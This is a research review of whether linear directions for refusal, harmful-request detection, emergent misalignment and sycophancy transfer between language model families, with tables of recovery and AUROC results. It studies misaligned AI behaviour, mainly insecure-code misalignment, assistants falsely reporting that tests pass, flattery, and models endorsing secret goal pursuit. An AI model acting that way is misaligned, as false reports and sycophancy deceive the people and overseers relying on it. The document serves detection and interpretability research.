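Bosco and Srinivasan used rotations to carry a probe for harmful requests from two transformers to Falcon-Mamba, a model that passes information between positions through a running state instead of attention. They measured the probe by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. When they left out one category of prompts at a time, the carried probes and Falcon-Mamba's own probe both averaged 0.95 on the missing category. On the hardest category, they scored 0.75 and 0.78. When the rotation was fitted on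 data that paired the two models' activations on different texts, the carried probe's AUROC fell to 0.33.

A match under rotation is better evidence of a shared representation than a successful ridge transfer, but a rotation can still match directions that play different roles. If half of the prompts are harmful, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is probably one of the largest directions in both models, and the best rotation will align these directions regardless of what they do in each model. Mismatching the prompts between the models also destroys this agreement if it mixes the two halves. Mismatching them only within each half would test whether the models share more than the division into harmful and harmless.

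A rotation can also miss a real correspondence. In case A, it would leave the direction (1, 1) unchanged, although the correct direction is (1, 0.1), which is 39 degrees away. A failed Procrustes transfer is therefore weak evidence that two models differ, just as a successful ridge transfer is weak evidence that they agree.

### A misalignment direction in four model families

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026), Syed tested whether a misalignment direction transfers between model families. Syed fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B on the same roughly 6,000 examples of insecure code, then measured misalignment by counting the responses, out of 115, in which the model wrote code or referred to insecure code. The count rose from 4 in each original model to 76 in Qwen, 72 in Llama, 50 in Ministral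 and 43 in Gemma.

For each family, Syed averaged the last-layer activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, and used the fine-tuned average minus the original average as the misalignment direction. Subtracting this direction from the fine-tuned model's activations reduced the number of responses with code by 51 in Llama, 38 each in Qwen and Ministral, and 21 in Gemma. Random and perpendicular directions of equal length changed at most two responses in Qwen, Llama and Ministral. In Gemma, one random direction failed the specificity test and three others passed. Adding the misalignment direction to the original models raised the number of responses with code from 4 to 14 in Qwen and had no effect in the other three, so the direction alone does not reproduce what fine-tuning did.

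Syed then fitted ridge maps between the families and tried all 12 transfers. Six of the transfers changed at most one response, including all three into Gemma. The table shows the other six. A control failed if its reduction was at least half that of the carried direction. The third control was a direction from the wrong layer or the wrong source model.

| Transfer | Responses with code before | After | Controls that failed |
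|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma to Qwen | 70 | 27 | Random, wrong layer or source |
| Qwen to Llama | 79 | 33 | All three |
| Gemma to Llama | 79 | 56 | All three |
| Qwen to Ministral | 55 | 30 | Random, perpendicular |
| Gemma to Ministral | 55 | 35 | All three |
| Ministral to Llama | 82 | 69 | All three |

The transferred directions reduced the number of responses showing the behavior by 13 to 46, but in every case a random direction of the same length achieved at least half that reduction. Syed concludes that the transfers disrupt the target model generally rather than acting on a shared misalignment direction. The published table records only whether each control passed, so a transferred direction could still have been up to twice as effective as a random one.

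The length of the carried directions may explain much of this. In Qwen, random directions as long as Qwen's own misalignment direction changed at most two responses, while a random direction as long as the one carried from Gemma removed code from at least 22. Since both were random, the second was probably much longer, and a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. The place of the intervention also matters. Syed applied it after the last layer, at the last token of the prompt, so it can directly change only the first token of the response. A different first token may be enough to make the model write a sentence instead of a block of code.

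The outcome is also narrow. Qwen's fine-tune wrote code in 8 of 15 responses to neutral reasoning questions, and Llama's did so in 12 of 15. Answering a riddle in Python is strange but not harmful or dishonest. Fifteen of the 115 prompts were about coding.

Syed's control for the effect of fine-tuning is hard to interpret too. A Qwen model fine-tuned on secure code showed no separation from the original, with 50.0 percent accuracy and an effect size of zero, compared with 99.6 percent accuracy for the insecure-code model. Fine-tuning normally shifts a model's average activations at least slightly, so an effect of exactly zero suggests this fine-tuning barely changed the model.

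### A refusal direction in eleven models

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports much more success in transferring directions between families. The study tested all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. One of the directions was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding it makes a model refuse even harmless requests. For example, Llama-3.1-70B refused to name three jobs related to computer programming when its own refusal direction was added.

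They measured how much of this effect a carried direction reproduced:

recovery = (refusals with the carried direction − refusals without any) / (refusals with the target's own direction − refusals without any)

The refusals in this formula are responses to 64 harmless prompts. Armstrong and colleagues gave all directions the same length, the shortest at which the target model's own direction made that model refuse at least half of the prompts. They did not use Mistral-7B as a target because it rarely refuses, so the refusal results cover 100 pairs.

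They also transferred a direction that picks the correct answer to multiple-choice questions and a probe that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The questions came from ARC, a science test, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The table shows recovery for refusal and the two question sets, and accuracy for sentiment. The target's own sentiment probes averaged 89.5 percent accuracy.

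| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts of the relevant kind | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| 600 school mathematics problems | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions, but carrying a random direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

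For refusal, the relevant prompts were unlabeled harmful and harmless instructions, and 16 of each were enough to reach 102 percent. Once the map included these prompts, model size and family made little difference. A refusal direction from Llama-3.2-1B had 101 percent of the effect of Llama-3.1-70B's own, and the reverse transfer reached 96 percent. Random directions, whether carried through the map or created in the target, recovered at most 1 percent, so these transfers pass the specificity control that Syed's transfers failed.

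The figure of 102 percent is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so a map that predicts the target's activations well on both kinds of prompt will turn the source's refusal direction into roughly the target's own. This would happen even if the two models distinguished the prompts in different ways. Armstrong and colleagues report that a direction built in the target from the same 16 prompts of each kind recovers 97 percent. They still regard the successful transfer as evidence that the mechanism corresponds.

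The 54 percent is more informative because the map was fitted only on ordinary questions. Something in how the models represent these questions evidently carries over to harmful requests. But the result varied widely by target model, from an average of 12 percent for Qwen2.5-7B to 81 percent for Gemma-2-2B.

CKA would not have predicted these differences. Halfway through the models, CKA averaged 0.84 between pairs, compared with 0.01 for shuffled prompts. For the same kind of models with the same overall similarity, recovery was 2 or 102 percent depending only on the prompts used to fit the map.

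### Coverage

Armstrong and colleagues explain the results by coverage, meaning how far the prompts used to fit the map vary along the direction to be carried. Ridge regression learns nothing about directions in which its data do not vary, and it maps them to zero. If δ is the direction in the source model, the coverage score is

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

S keeps the fraction s/(s + λ) along a direction in which the prompts' squared activations add up to s. Suppose λ is 1, assistant A's first unit represents the programming language and its second a false report, and the team wants to carry the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the prompts vary strongly in language, with s = 99, but none involves a false report, the map keeps 99 percent of the first component and none of the second. Coverage is then 0.59, and the carried direction changes only the language. If a few prompts involve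 false reports, giving s = 1 for the second unit, coverage rises to 0.72. With s = 99 for both units, it is 0.99.

They also proved a bound on the angle θ between the carried direction and the target's own:

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

Here κ is at least 1, and it is large if the relation between the models shrinks this direction much more than others. For κ = 1, the angle is at most 6 degrees at a coverage of 0.995 and at most 28 degrees at a coverage of 0.88. For κ = 3, a coverage of 0.88 does not limit the angle. The proof assumes that, at least on the prompts in question, the target's activations are a linear function of the source's activations, plus noise.

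In the experiments, coverage distinguished successful transfers from failed ones fairly well. Refusal transfers with a coverage score of at least 0.95 recovered 99 percent of the effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4 percent. Topic alone doesn't determine coverage. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but the map fitted on them recovered only 16 percent of the ARC effect. This is because the model applies the correctness direction after reading a question together with a proposed answer, and the ordinary questions came without answers.

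Coverage is a poor predictor of which models correspond. When Armstrong and colleagues kept the map's prompts fixed and compared pairs of models, the rank correlation between coverage and refusal recovery was −0.05. Coverage shows whether a map has had suitable data, which is only one condition for transfer.

Low coverage could explain part of Syed's failure. Activations from the 115 prompts vary along at most 114 directions, while Gemma-2-2B's layers have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction would have a coverage of at most about 0.22. The misalignment direction is not random, so its coverage may be higher. However, Syed defined it as the shift from the original model to the fine-tuned one, and fitted the maps on what the paper calls "aligned activations", which apparently means the original models' activations. If so, the data did not include the effect of fine-tuning, and the maps could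 transfer the shift only to the extent that it resembled differences between ordinary prompts.

Poor coverage would explain why the carried directions in Syed's study did no better than random ones, but not why random directions had such large effects. In Armstrong and colleagues' low-coverage transfers, the carried directions hardly changed the target's behavior because they did not exceed the target's own direction in length. Syed's results probably reflect both poor coverage and overly long directions. Nobody has published coverage scores for Syed's maps, and Armstrong and colleagues cite the study without testing their coverage explanation on it.

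If the team improved coverage by fitting the map on activations from both original and both fine-tuned models, with each version of A paired with the same version of B, the map would learn to turn A's shift into B's. The transfer would then succeed almost automatically, as it does for refusal once the map has been fitted on harmful and harmless prompts. It would be fairer to add activations from several harmless fine-tunes of both models instead, so that the map covers the kinds of shift that fine-tuning produces without being fitted on the misaligned ones.

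### From small models to large ones

Transfer from a small model to a large one would be particularly useful, because researchers usually build model organisms from small models. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that a linear map plus a constant relates the representations of models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. They fitted maps between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens of text, far more data than Syed or Armstrong and colleagues used, and used the maps to transfer steering directions between the models. A refusal direction transferred from either model had about the same effect as the other model's own, though they tested only 15 responses at each steering strength.

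They also used multiple-choice questions, some about misaligned attitudes, including one on whether the model would say it can pursue its goals better in secret. On most sets of questions, directions from the 2B model changed the 9B model's answers much as the 9B model's own directions did. This is evidence of transfer between sizes, but agreeing with a statement about secrecy is different from acting secretly. The main comparison was also with the large model's own directions, not with random ones. Their formula adds the map's constant to each carried direction, but the constant should cancel because a direction is a difference between two activations. If the constant is large, all carried directions will point in nearly the same way.

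Bello and colleagues' second piece of evidence does not hold up. Using SAEs with 16,384 latents for each Gemma model, they predicted the small model's latent directions from the large model's by linear regression, pairing latents by their number. The error was about 114. But latent numbers are arbitrary, and the regression had 3,584 predictors for each latent. If every direction has length one, as is usual, two unrelated dictionaries would give an error of about 113.

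Rare features seem to transfer badly even within this family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* tested directions that control the output language.

In this 2025 paper, steering Gemma-2-2B with its own direction for Bulgarian was 31 percent accurate, compared with 1 percent for a direction mapped from Gemma-2-9B. For Czech, the figures were 42 and 2 percent. Directions for languages that are more common in web text transferred better, as one would expect if the map was trained on too little text in the rarer ones. False reports about software tests would also be rare in ordinary text, so a direction for them might transfer poorly too.

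Success rates can be high even when there is little effect to transfer. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal that transferred steering directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. The transferred directions had the intended effect 71.0 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for the target model's own directions and 65.7 percent for the baseline. The transferred directions' advantage was not statistically significant, and the target model's own directions exceeded the baseline by only 2.3 percentage points.

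### Many layers and shared dictionaries

All these maps connect one layer of the source to one layer of the target. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (October 2026) dropped this restriction in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. Their method predicts each target layer from a weighted mixture of all source layers, and the weights can change with the prompt. They trained it on about 1,000 conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of models from three families.

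The method predicted each target layer's activations from a band of neighboring source layers at roughly the same relative depth. When Sudakov and colleagues restricted it to one source layer per target layer, it performed worse on every retrieval measure. In transfers from smaller to larger models, the predicted activation was closest to the right prompt's activation 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a similar map that paired layers by depth. The improvement was greatest between model families.

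The benefit for probes was smaller. When they applied one model's probe for hallucinated answers to another model's mapped activations, the AUROC rose from 0.664 to 0.693 in transfers from small to large models, and from 0.654 to 0.658 in the other direction. For the team, the result mainly means a failed transfer between two single layers doesn't rule out a correspondence, because model B may do over several layers what model A does in one. But a map that draws on every layer has more ways to construct the target's own direction, so it needs stricter controls.

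Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, transferred directions between models through a shared dictionary of latents instead of a regression. They trained a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with some latents shared by both models and 5 percent reserved for features of only one model. They then transferred a sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen.

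1. Find the shared latents whose directions in Llama have the highest cosine with the sycophancy direction.
2. Take the same latents' directions in Qwen.
3. Average them, with the cosines as weights.

Steering Qwen with the transferred direction produced flattery very similar to the steered Llama's. The highest cosine similarity between the sycophancy direction and any single latent was only 0.38, so the crosscoder had not simply learned one sycophancy latent for both models. Of these transfers between families, this one comes closest to succeeding for misaligned behavior. However, the evidence consists of example outputs, and Syed notes that the study has no random or perpendicular controls. Sycophancy is also common in human writing and in assistants, and two models that can produce it on demand may do so for different reasons.

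The same crosscoder found features that only one model had. Qwen had latents for Chinese government narratives, and Llama had one for American exceptionalism. To check these, Jiralerspong and Bricken used linear regression to map a latent's direction into the other model, then had a language model compare the effects. They count a failed transfer as strong evidence that the feature belongs to one model. Given Armstrong and colleagues' results, poor coverage could also explain a failed transfer.

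### Why success with refusal does not settle the case for misalignment

No published study appears to have transferred a misalignment direction between model families and shown that it works better than random directions of equal length. The successful transfers have been of directions for refusal, sentiment, truthfulness and correct answers, which are probably easier to transfer than misalignment.

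Developers train nearly all assistants to refuse similar requests, often in similar words, so two companies using similar examples may well arrive at similar refusal directions. Nobody trains commercial assistants to give false reports, and if two of them do so, one may have learned it from rewards for passing tests and the other from rewards for pleasing users. Even in fine-tunes of a single base model, Li and colleagues found that removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical-advice model made the medical-advice model more misaligned. If directions don't agree within one model family, a linear map can't be expected to find agreement between families.

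Refusal is also easier to compare across models than false reporting, because harmful and harmless instructions differ in their text, which both models receive. Researchers therefore know which activations to pair, and a small set of prompts covers the difference. Whether an assistant gives a false report depends on how it handles a failed test, so the same prompt may lead model A to lie and model B to answer honestly. That prompt then gives no pair of activations in which both models are about to lie. Sentiment is even easier to compare, because any model trained on reviews needs to represent it, and a successful probe shows only that the target model has the information.

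A convincing test would have to start with one direction that specifically controls false reports in A and another that does so in B. The team would fit the map without examples of either assistant lying, scale the carried direction to the length of B's own, and compare its effect with that of random directions from A carried through the same map. It could also set the strength as Sadeghi and Becker do, so that every direction changes the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. This would make it harder for a direction to succeed merely by disrupting the model. Carrying over the direction from a harmless fine-tune of A would show whether any direction produced by fine-tuning works as well. If only the misalignment direction reduced B's false reports, and B still reported passing tests correctly, the two assistants would share at least one causally relevant direction.
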